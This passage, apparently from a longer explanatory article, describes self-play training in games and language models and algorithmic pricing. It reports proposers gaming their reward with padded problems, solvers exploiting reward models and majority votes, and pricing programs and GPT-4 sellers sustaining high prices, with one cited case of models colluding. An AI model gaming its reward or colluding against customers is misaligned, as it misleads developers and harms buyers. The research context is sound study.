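It is less clear that self-play caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider it a likely cause, because a program that plays only against its own style may never learn to judge unfamiliar positions. Their test of a vision transformer rules out one type of network as the explanation. But the defenders were trained on ring positions and still failed on new variations that a human would find easy, so poor generalisation by neural networks must be part of the problem. The nine rounds of attack and defence also didn't cycle. With a modest amount of search, each defender could usually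 beat all the earlier attackers and lost only to new ones.

### Training against past opponents

The simplest remedy for cycling is to freeze the opponent. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this makes the opponent an ordinary part of the environment. The program then has a fixed target, but it learns only to beat that opponent.

Training against a pool of its old versions helps a program stay able to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the pool contains every strategy in a suitably defined layer of the spinning top, anything that beats the whole pool must come from a higher layer. They also simulated learners that each had to beat a pool on average. With small pools the learners cycled through strategies, but above a critical size they reached the best strategy in almost all the real games. In a purely cyclic game, no pool was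 large enough. Developers can't usually tell whether their pool covers a layer. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman level at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained partly against its past versions, but human players still found ways to exploit it.

*Fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, trains each new strategy against the average of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock adds paper. The average is then half rock and half paper, and the best reply is paper again. Paper and scissors are now equally good replies, and if the program picks scissors, it will pick it twice more. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as -1, the best opponent can gain 0.17 per game against the average of one rock, two papers and three scissors, down from 1 at the start. This gain is the average's exploitability, and in two-player zero-sum games it eventually falls to zero. The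 newest strategy has no such guarantee. In this example it is always a single move, so an opponent who knows it can win every game.

The *double oracle* method gives less weight to old strategies that no longer matter. It finds the equilibrium of a smaller game, in which players can choose only from the strategies trained so far, and trains the next strategy against that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the method starts with rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the method then adds scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy beats that mixture, so the method stops.

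*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, apply this idea to large games by using reinforcement learning to find each reply. In tests by Balduzzi and colleagues, versions of PSRO greatly outperformed self-play on games in which players divide limited resources between several contests. But the theoretical guarantee assumes that every reply is the best possible one, and reinforcement learning finds only approximate replies. The method can also need many replies, each of which takes a full training run.

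AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a *league* of opponents instead. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), the league contained main agents, main exploiters that trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters that looked for weaknesses shared across the whole league. The main agents then trained against what the exploiters had found. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues credit these separate pools with keeping AlphaStar robust to a wide range of strategies. In effect, this method measures exploitability during training and corrects the weaknesses found, but the exploiters are not guaranteed to find every weakness.

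### Staying close to a fixed policy

A program can also avoid cycling by paying a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. *Magnetic mirror descent*, which Rudolph and colleagues describe, chooses each new policy π to maximise:

(expected value of π) − *α* × (distance from ρ to π) − (1/*η*) × (distance from the current policy to π)

Here ρ is the reference policy (the magnet), *α* sets how strongly it pulls, and *η* sets how far the policy can move in one step. The distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

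In rock-paper-scissors with equal thirds as the magnet, the penalty makes the product *rps* rise continuously under gradual learning, so the program spirals inward to the equilibrium instead of circling it. With a different magnet, the program still settles, but only near the equilibrium. For example, with a magnet of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors and an *α* of 0.1, it settles at about 34% rock, 35% paper and 31% scissors. The best opponent can then win 0.03 per game, compared with 0.25 against the magnet. Reducing *α* to 0.01 lowers this to about 0.002, but the circling takes about ten times as long to die away.

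The program can get closer to the true equilibrium by gradually weakening the penalty, or by letting the learning settle, making the resulting policy the new reference, and starting again. In the example with an *α* of 0.1, each restart cuts the distance to equal thirds by a factor of about six. *R-NaD* (regularised Nash dynamics) uses the second method, changing its reference only after the learning has settled.

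DeepMind used R-NaD to build DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. DeepNash placed third among players on the Gravon website, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer said he would expect it to do very well at the World Championship.

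Ataraxos achieved more at a much lower cost. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025) trained it for a few thousand dollars, and it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Its reference policy for moves picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece, so a reference policy can prevent cycling without containing any knowledge of good play.

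When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too slowly, the program's play stayed underdeveloped. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then became predictable, lost much of its ability to learn, and was often easy to exploit. They measured progress by the program's results against a fixed opponent, not against itself.

The match also gave Niemeijer three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Visitors to the 2025 World Championship then lost 38 of 40 games against it. These results make an easy exploit less likely, though people also played KataGo for years without finding the ring attack.

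The theoretical guarantees are weaker for large systems than for rock-paper-scissors. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that self-play with a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts a policy directly towards actions that earn more, approaches an equilibrium of the penalised game. The proof covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one. That equilibrium can also be exploitable in the original game, as the example with the uneven magnet showed.

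Diplomacy has seven players who form and break alliances, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply. A program that trains only with copies of itself can also develop habits that make no sense to human allies. Some developers have therefore used a model that imitates human players as the reference, and penalised their programs for moving away from it. This keeps a program's play recognisable to people, but it doesn't guarantee low exploitability. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that a Diplomacy program that also used a language model to negotiate reached human level.

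### Whether the complicated methods are necessary

Rudolph and colleagues compared these approaches in 7,000 training runs on their five games, using exact exploitability. The more specialised methods, including PSRO and R-NaD, did not outperform general-purpose policy-gradient methods. This doesn't mean that careless self-play is safe, because the general-purpose methods also limit the size of each step and reward the program for keeping its choices random, which has a similar effect to a penalty for moving away from a uniform policy. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers got poor results from these methods partly because they set this reward too low.

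Straka and colleagues tested the same idea on Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. Their program trained only against its current self, without a league, old opponents or human games, though it received a reward for keeping its choices random. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial against people and other programs. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

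The version that played these games averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. From round 4,000 onwards, such averages beat the newest version in about 59% of games. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out sudden changes and preserves replies to opponents that the newest version no longer meets. Averaging strategies similarly counters the cycling in rock-paper-scissors, but averaging a network's parameters is different, and the theorem about regret does not cover it.

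The rankings show that the program is very strong against the people and programs that play Generals.io, but not how exploitable it is, because ordinary opponents play to win in general and have only a limited number of games to find a weakness. KataGo, for example, was already superhuman when Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat it.

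## Language models that train against themselves

Unlike Go and Stratego, most of the work people give to language models has no rules that determine who has won, so a model that trains against itself needs a different kind of game. Researchers usually give the model two roles, a *proposer* that writes problems and a *solver* that tries to answer them. The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer earns one for problems that the solver finds neither trivial nor impossible. One network can play both roles with different prompts, or each role can have its own copy of the same starting model.

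This arrangement is a reference loop because a good problem is one that suits the solver's current ability, and that ability depends on the problems the solver has practised on.

### How the solver sets the difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the solver attempt each problem several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposer gets nothing. Otherwise the proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, so the best problem is one that the solver nearly always gets wrong. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, used a rule that pays most when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts, the two rules give these rewards:

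| Right answers out of eight | Absolute Zero rule | SPICE rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 |

If training raises the solver's score on a problem from one out of eight to seven out of eight, the problem's value under the Absolute Zero rule falls from 0.88 to 0.13, although its wording hasn't changed. The proposer then has to find a harder problem, which keeps the practice at the right level. But both rules equally reward problems that are hard because they are ambiguous or because their official answers are wrong, so something outside the loop has to establish which answers are right.

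### Where the right answers come from

In Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, the Python programming language is a fixed reference because its output doesn't depend on the opinion of the proposer or the solver. For one type of task, the proposer writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program, and the solver predicts the output. For the others, the solver works out a missing input or the program itself. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters that already specialised in code gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on tests of coding and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics alone, despite practising only on code. Absolute Zero also beat earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of problems chosen by people, by 1.8 points on average.

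In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the solver answer each problem several times and treated its most common answer as correct, without using Python. They reported that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. When Liu and colleagues ran R-Zero on their own set of tests, the same model gained about 4.7 and 2.1 points.

Ordinary instructions often have no single right answer, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) scores answers with a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The solver learns to raise the score this model gives, and the proposer learns to lower it. This rule does not discourage impossible requests, and after 1,500 rounds the proposer was asking for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second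 score, given by the original model, for clear requests and useful answers.

After self-play with the added quality score, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct won 40.6% of comparisons against its original version, with GPT-4o as the judge. Ties counted separately, so an even match would give a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts did about as well, at 40.9%. Further training that model by self-play raised its win rate to 43.1% with the quality score, but lowered it to 40.0% without the score.

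Search engines offer another source of truth. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) give the proposer an answer, such as a person's name. The proposer searches Wikipedia for facts about it and uses them to write a question with that answer, which the solver must find by running its own searches.

A proposer could win this game by writing questions that have no valid answer. To prevent this, the system first gives the solver each question along with the proposer's search results, and discards the question if the solver fails. A proposer that had read about five people could still pass this check by asking which of them was born first, a question the solver could answer easily, but only with those five documents. Lu and colleagues made this harder by adding four irrelevant documents to the search results. Removing the check lowered the average score on simpler questions from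 60.0 to 49.5, and on questions that need several steps from 41.6 to 36.7.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall score rose from 41.5 to 49.5, and the 32B version's rose from 55.1 to 58.5. The base 7B model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, rose from 22.3 to 48.7, but much of that gain probably came from learning to use the search tool. The training also used some human data, since the answers came from public question sets.

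The proposer's searches can also help the solver more directly. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed a third copy of the model how the proposer had built each question, then trained the solver both to answer correctly and to imitate that copy's word choices. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B averaged 40.0 across seven sets of questions, compared with 34.7 for a search program trained on human-labelled examples.

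### What the documents added

In SPICE, the proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The solver doesn't see the passage. This covers subjects that Python can't check, and it gives the proposer information that the solver may lack. Liu and colleagues also ran the earlier methods on the same models, with these average scores:

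| Method | Source of right answers | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | Solver's majority vote | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| SPICE | Documents | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best on all four models. On Qwen3-4B, it also beat a version that used a fixed 32B model to write the questions and scored 43.0. A proposer that adapts to the solver can therefore be more useful than a larger, fixed one.

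The documents explain only part of the gain. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, SPICE scored 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them, so about three fifths of the improvement over the original model remained. The proposer's reward mattered as much, since the score was also 40.7 when SPICE kept the documents but used the Absolute Zero rule for difficulty.

Rewarding a 50% success rate is not necessarily better. When Chae, Alam and Rastogi tried such a rule in Absolute Zero (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025), final accuracy fell by 2%.

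The table also shows R-Zero close behind Absolute Zero, and slightly ahead on one model, although R-Zero judges answers only by the solver's own majority vote. Over a short run, voting can work nearly as well as checking answers with Python, but the risk grows as training continues. Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero starts to get worse after three or four rounds, and that the accuracy of its majority answers falls from 79% to 63%.

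### Whether the model learns anything new

Self-play might improve a model only by making it more consistent at things it could already do. Chae and colleagues tested this on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. The models trained with Absolute Zero did better than the originals when *k* was small and worse when *k* was large, though the difference at large *k* was not statistically significant.

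Training can raise a model's accuracy on single attempts while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. With 100 attempts at each, it has a 99% chance of solving each problem. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average on single attempts rises from 5% to 45%, but its average with 100 attempts falls from 99% to 50% because it never solves the second problem.

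Chae and colleagues argue that the original model limits what self-play can achieve, because training can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes produces. This holds for solutions with a probability of exactly zero, but language models assign some tiny probability to almost any text. The practical limit is therefore how rare a solution can be before training fails to find it. A proposer could move that limit by supplying easier problems that lead up to a hard one.

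Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, which checks every proof. For each statement the solver hadn't proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored these simpler statements for relevance and clarity. After 6.3 million generated texts, the 7B solver had proved more of the original statements than a 671B model could with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had generated about 1,900 texts per original statement, including its work on practice problems.

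The comparisons with other 7B runs are more informative. Self-play proved more statements than sampling many proofs in parallel, and its estimated long-run success rate was 7% higher than that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning run. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that the ordinary run never solved, although self-play had about twice as many attempts. These results suggest that, with an outside checker, self-play can find solutions that would be very hard to find by sampling or ordinary training.

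### Why long runs stall

Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see what kept it improving. Without the guide, the proposer learned to make problems of the right difficulty by joining many statements with "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements, and the problems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more problems it could learn from, but proved fewer of the original statements than it did with the guide.

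The guide modestly raised the estimated long-run success rate, from 65.5% to 67.1%, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unsolved statements mattered more. When the researchers removed both the guide and the statements, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The list of statements was a fixed reference for the proposer, as Lean was for the solver.

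Freezing the proposer prevents it from exploiting its reward, but the solver soon masters the kinds of problem the proposer writes. The solver can also stall training. Under one method, its answers became so uniform that it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, give a more general explanation. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round contains more information that the model can learn, and that producing more data doesn't ensure this. They recommend bringing in outside information and increasing the model's size or computing budget as the material gets harder. *Tool-R0* (2026) offers some support for increasing model size. In its experiments on teaching models to use software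 tools, smaller models levelled off early, while a 3B model was still improving after five rounds.

### Group averages and tournaments

Many of these systems train the solver with *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), which can work with an absolute objective despite its name. The solver writes a group of answers to the same problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The reward can still be 1 if Python confirms the answer and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the other answers.

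In a tournament, a judge compares the answers in pairs, and each answer's reward is its share of wins, so the reward depends on the other answers from the start.

Suppose the solver writes answers A, B, C and D, and a judge who must always pick a winner prefers them in that order. After subtracting the average, the rewards are:

| Group | Reward for being right (A, B, C, D) | Reward for share of wins (A, B, C, D) |
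|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +0.50, +0.17, −0.17, −0.50 |
| All four are wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.50, +0.17, −0.17, −0.50 |
| All four are right | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.50, +0.17, −0.17, −0.50 |

When every answer is wrong, GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward gets no training signal from the group, while the tournament still makes A more likely. This helps if A came closest to a solution and does harm if A was only the best presented. When every answer is right, the tournament still makes D less likely.

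The average win rate is always one half, so it can't show whether the answers are improving, just as a chess program's results against a copy of itself can't. When rewards are right-or-wrong, the average that GRPO subtracts is the solver's success rate, which a developer can record.

The two methods become more alike when the reward is a graded score. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation. If a reward model gives four poor answers 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, the results are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 give the same results, so the best of four nearly identical bad answers is reinforced as strongly as an excellent one. Liu and colleagues left this division out of SPICE to avoid amplifying noise.

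### How a model can raise its own marks

A vote among a model's own answers measures how much they agree, not whether they are right. Suppose the right answer to a question is 8, and in 16 attempts a solver answers 7 ten times and 8 six times. If each answer's reward is the share of answers that match it, 7 gets 0.63 and 8 gets 0.38, so training makes 7 more common. Once all 16 answers are 7, the average reward has risen from 0.53 to 1, and accuracy has fallen from 38% to zero. Every answer now gets the average reward, so under GRPO the reward no longer changes the model.

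In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in Qwen3-4B-Base, which had to predict the output of Python programs. They tested rewards for agreement and rewards for matching Python's output, with and without a filter on the proposer's programs. The filter accepted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Before this training, the model's predictions were correct about 14% of the time.

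| Solver's reward | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Python's output | 71% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Agreeing with its other answers | 67% | 0.2% to 0.7% |

Without the filter, the agreement reward reached its maximum within about 200 training steps, while accuracy fell to almost zero. The reward for matching Python also failed, but because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output changed from run to run. In a simpler artificial language, where every program has exactly one output, solvers trained without a filter stayed near their starting accuracy with the grounded reward but still got worse with the agreement reward.

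Surprisingly, checking the proposer's problems against Python made the collapse faster when the solver was rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues think this is because clear, well-formed problems make it easier for the answers to converge, whether they are right or wrong.

These results suggest that developers should check problems as carefully as answers. However, they come from one small model and at most 700 training steps, and the filter works only on problems that a computer can run. Even with the strict filter, progress stopped, and late in the run fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were still entering the training set.

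Essays and advice have no such filter, so developers often use a model as the judge. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, gave judges 150 comparisons designed to expose a preference for longer, better formatted or more confident answers. GPT-5.1 chose correctly in 54% of them and GPT-4o-mini in 37%. Explicit marking criteria raised their accuracy to 75% and 64%, which still leaves many mistakes for a solver to exploit. Kuba and colleagues' solver learned to exploit one reward model by answering most requests in Python code, even when code didn't help.

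### Checks that reveal the problem

The simplest check on a model that trains against itself is a fixed test scored by something other than the training reward. Kuba and colleagues found that scores from their weaker reward model rose while results on a separate test did not. Even a reliable reward model can reward the wrong things in situations its makers did not test, so it also helps to use a different judge.

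The test has to include the kind of problem the model is training on, because an average over a broader mix of tasks can hide a collapse. Pu and colleagues let varying shares of invalid programs through their filter. When 40% got through, accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%, but the broader average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%.

A model's scores in its own training game can mislead in either direction. When Lu and colleagues trained the solver against a fixed proposer, its success rate in the game climbed to about 90%, but its scores on two sets of questions from outside the game rose and then fell. When both roles learned, the solver's success rate eventually dipped because the proposer's questions were getting harder, while its scores on the outside questions held up.

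Freezing one role separates these effects. Liu and colleagues tested later SPICE solvers on questions from an early proposer, and the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. They also gave an early solver questions from later proposers, and its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. The solver had therefore improved and the proposer's questions had become harder, as intended. But beating one old opponent doesn't rule out cycling or show that the harder questions are worth answering.

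Developers can also test the model's judgement directly. *S³Gym* (2026) has models play seven text-based games and estimate the reward for each of their own moves, while a program records the true rewards and hides them from the models. The models then apply what they learned to stricter versions of the games. Training on their own experience made them much better at some games and much worse at others. Comparing their estimates with the true rewards shows whether a model misjudged its moves or judged them correctly but failed to learn from them.

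## Prices set by watching rivals

Many online sellers now use software to set prices, but few prices climb like that of the biology book that reached $23 million. The booksellers' programs based their prices only on each other's, whereas most sellers also consider their costs and how many people will buy. These act as fixed references and usually prevent a runaway. But sellers who watch each other closely can still settle at a stable price above the competitive level.

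### Why most prices do not explode

Suppose two online shops sell similar headphones, which cost them £10 a pair. A shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 100 − 2*p* + *r* pairs a day. Its daily profit is (*p* − 10)(100 − 2*p* + *r*), which is highest when *p* = 30 + *r*/4.

The £30 comes from cost and demand, and a £1 change in the rival's price moves the shop's own price by only 25p. The loop gain is 1/16, so both prices soon settle at £40, and each shop earns £1,800 a day.

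Prices would have a limit even if the shops acted together, because customers can always buy nothing. A company that owned both shops would charge £55 and earn £2,025 a day from each. At £100, nobody would buy. Watching rivals can therefore push prices up from £40, but if both shops go above £55, they earn less than they would at £55.

### Fast and slow sellers

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers of these products. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

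A difference in speed can raise the headphone shops' prices. Suppose one shop changes its price once a day, and the other responds within minutes by charging £30 plus a quarter of the slow shop's price. If the slow shop cuts its price, the fast shop cuts too, so the slow shop gains fewer customers than it would against a rival with a fixed price. Its best price is now £42.14, and the fast shop responds with £40.54. The slow shop earns £1,808 a day and the fast one £1,865, both more than before, without any agreement or threat.

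The price gap in this example is only 4%, and retailers' prices can differ for many reasons besides speed. When Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to their data, they estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. In the model, each retailer would rather be faster or slower than its rivals than equally fast. Sellers can buy this speed, and MacKay and Brown told Britain's competition regulator about one supplier that charged $249 a month to respond to rivals within 90 seconds and $79 a month for hourly changes.

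Prices can rise further if both shops follow each other automatically. In the table, each shop chooses a rule in advance, and the two rules together determine the prices.

| Rule used by both shops | Loop gain | Price | Each earns per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge £40 | 0 | £40 | £1,800 |
| Charge £23 plus half the rival's price | 0.25 | £46 | £1,944 |
| Charge £12.50 plus three quarters of the rival's price | 0.56 | £50 | £2,000 |
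| Match the rival's price | 1 | Undetermined | At most £2,025, at £55 |

When the loop gain is below one, neither shop can earn more by changing its rule alone. The more closely a rival follows, the less a shop gains by cutting its price, so prices rise towards the monopoly level. The fixed amount in the middle two rules keeps prices stable, as a weight on cost does, but it doesn't make them competitive.

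Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) shows that one fast seller can force prices up on its own. For example, the fast headphone shop could charge £53.50 as long as the slow one charges £68, and drop to £10 whenever the slow one charges anything else. The slow shop would earn £1,015 a day by charging £68 and at most £1,012.50 at any other price. The fast shop would earn about £2,650, well above its £2,025 share of monopoly profit, and customers would be worse off than under a monopoly. The slow shop needs no foresight, because the fast one responds almost immediately. However, the fast shop has to stick to its rule even when that means selling at cost.

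### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In these examples, people choose the rules. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn to keep prices high by trial and error. Their programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, which gave 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it kept an estimate of long-run profit. After each period, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

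new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

Here *α* is the speed of learning, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ* is how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

The simulated customers could buy from either seller or not at all. With a cost of 1, a seller charging 3 would attract fewer than 2% of customers even if its rival's price were infinite. Prices therefore could not rise without limit, but they still ended up well above the competitive level. Across different learning settings, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In the main experiment, they were 85% of the way with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

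A seller might keep its price high because it expects a rival to punish a cut. If two headphone shops both charge £55, one of them can cut its price to £43.75 and earn £253 more that day. But if both then charge £40 for two days, that shop loses £225 a day, which is more than it gained in total. The software in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) punished a cut for only one round, which was enough to make undercutting unprofitable in its market.

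To test whether trained pricing programs punish price cuts, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish cuts, and they charged close to the competitive price.

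Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, challenge this explanation. They froze 1,024 trained pairs of programs and found that 914 returned to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point. Forcing a program to *raise* its price produced the same response as forcing a cut, although a rise gives the rival nothing to punish. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable. Getting the same response to a price rise also weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that a simple return to the usual pattern could not easily explain why prices fell further after a small cut.

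Other programs may sometimes learn real punishments. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a faster learning method and found that punishment made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36% of simulations.

Which remedies will work depends on why prices are high. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to the learning rule so that threats can no longer sustain high prices. If prices are high because the programs haven't found a profitable price cut, removing threats may not lower prices.

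### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that choose to adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, they used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations.

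Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. In the 2020 working-paper version, Assad et al. reported a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted, and no change where only one did.

The results suggest that the software weakened competition, since stations without competitors should also have gained if it had only been better at predicting demand. The results do not establish how it weakened competition. As Brown and MacKay point out, the stations' programs might have learned to collude, or both stations might have committed to following each other. The results fit less well with a single fast seller raising prices by itself, because margins did not rise when only one station adopted the software.

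### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the learning programs with GPT-4 in the same kind of market, where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each copy received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention that the competitor was a computer.

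Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions 21 times each. With the version that added that lower prices usually lead to more sales, the sellers charged an average of 1.69. With the version that repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, prices were higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. When the researchers reran the second version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

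Some of GPT-4's notes mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected its prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both replacements erased the rest of the notes, so that can't explain why their effects were opposite.

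The sellers responded only weakly to each other. With the instructions that led to higher prices, a seller raised its price by about 0.10 in the period after its rival raised its price by 1. Each seller's price also tends to persist, so the estimates imply a lasting response of about 0.20 and a loop gain of about 0.04. Small changes in price therefore die out quickly, and the high price remains.

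A high price can still be a poor choice for one of the sellers. When Fish and colleagues gave each seller a different version of the instructions, the seller who was told that lower prices increase sales volume charged less and earned more. Merchants therefore have a reason to choose such instructions, but prices stay above the competitive level even if both merchants do.

Some customers in this market choose a more expensive product. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible ways, and in 25 of the pairings prices were near cost after 10 million periods. The seven did not include Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs kept more than 77% of the extra profit even when their products were identical,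 so the choice of learning method matters.

The results for language models depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Models that saw the full history of prices and chose one price every period kept prices high. Models that saw summaries of their past results and chose probabilities over prices every 25 periods moved their prices towards cost. When Bichler and colleagues mixed set-ups, one model sometimes kept its price high while the other undercut it by just enough to win the customers. The expensive seller then briefly cut its price to make some sales before raising it again.

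In these experiments, the models could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Undercutting and jumping back

Prices can also cycle without settling. Suppose two sellers offer an identical item that costs them £10, one customer arrives each round, and nobody will pay more than £20. The sellers take turns changing their prices, and the customer buys from whoever is cheaper. If each undercuts the other by £1, the price falls to £11.

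The next seller to move would make no profit at £10, so it raises its price to £20 and loses one sale to its rival, which is still charging £11. The rival can then charge £19 and keep the next customer, and the undercutting starts again. Over a full cycle of ten rounds, customers pay an average of £14.60. The seller that raises its price to £20 makes £20 profit and the other makes £26, whereas both would have made nothing if they had stayed at £10.

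Harrington (2024) notes that petrol prices often follow this pattern, rising sharply and then falling gradually. Some repricing companies build the jump into their software. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* calls this a "resetting" strategy, in which a program regularly raises its price to encourage competitors to do the same.

In one study of online sellers, firms that started using repricing software cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. But when a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Price cycles were fairly rare, even though the study selected products with at least one seller using the software.

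Calvano and colleagues also found cycles in their simulations, although most were small. About 24% of runs ended with prices alternating between two levels, and 12% had longer cycles. The longer cycles produced slightly lower profits than steady prices did.

### The penny-price fault

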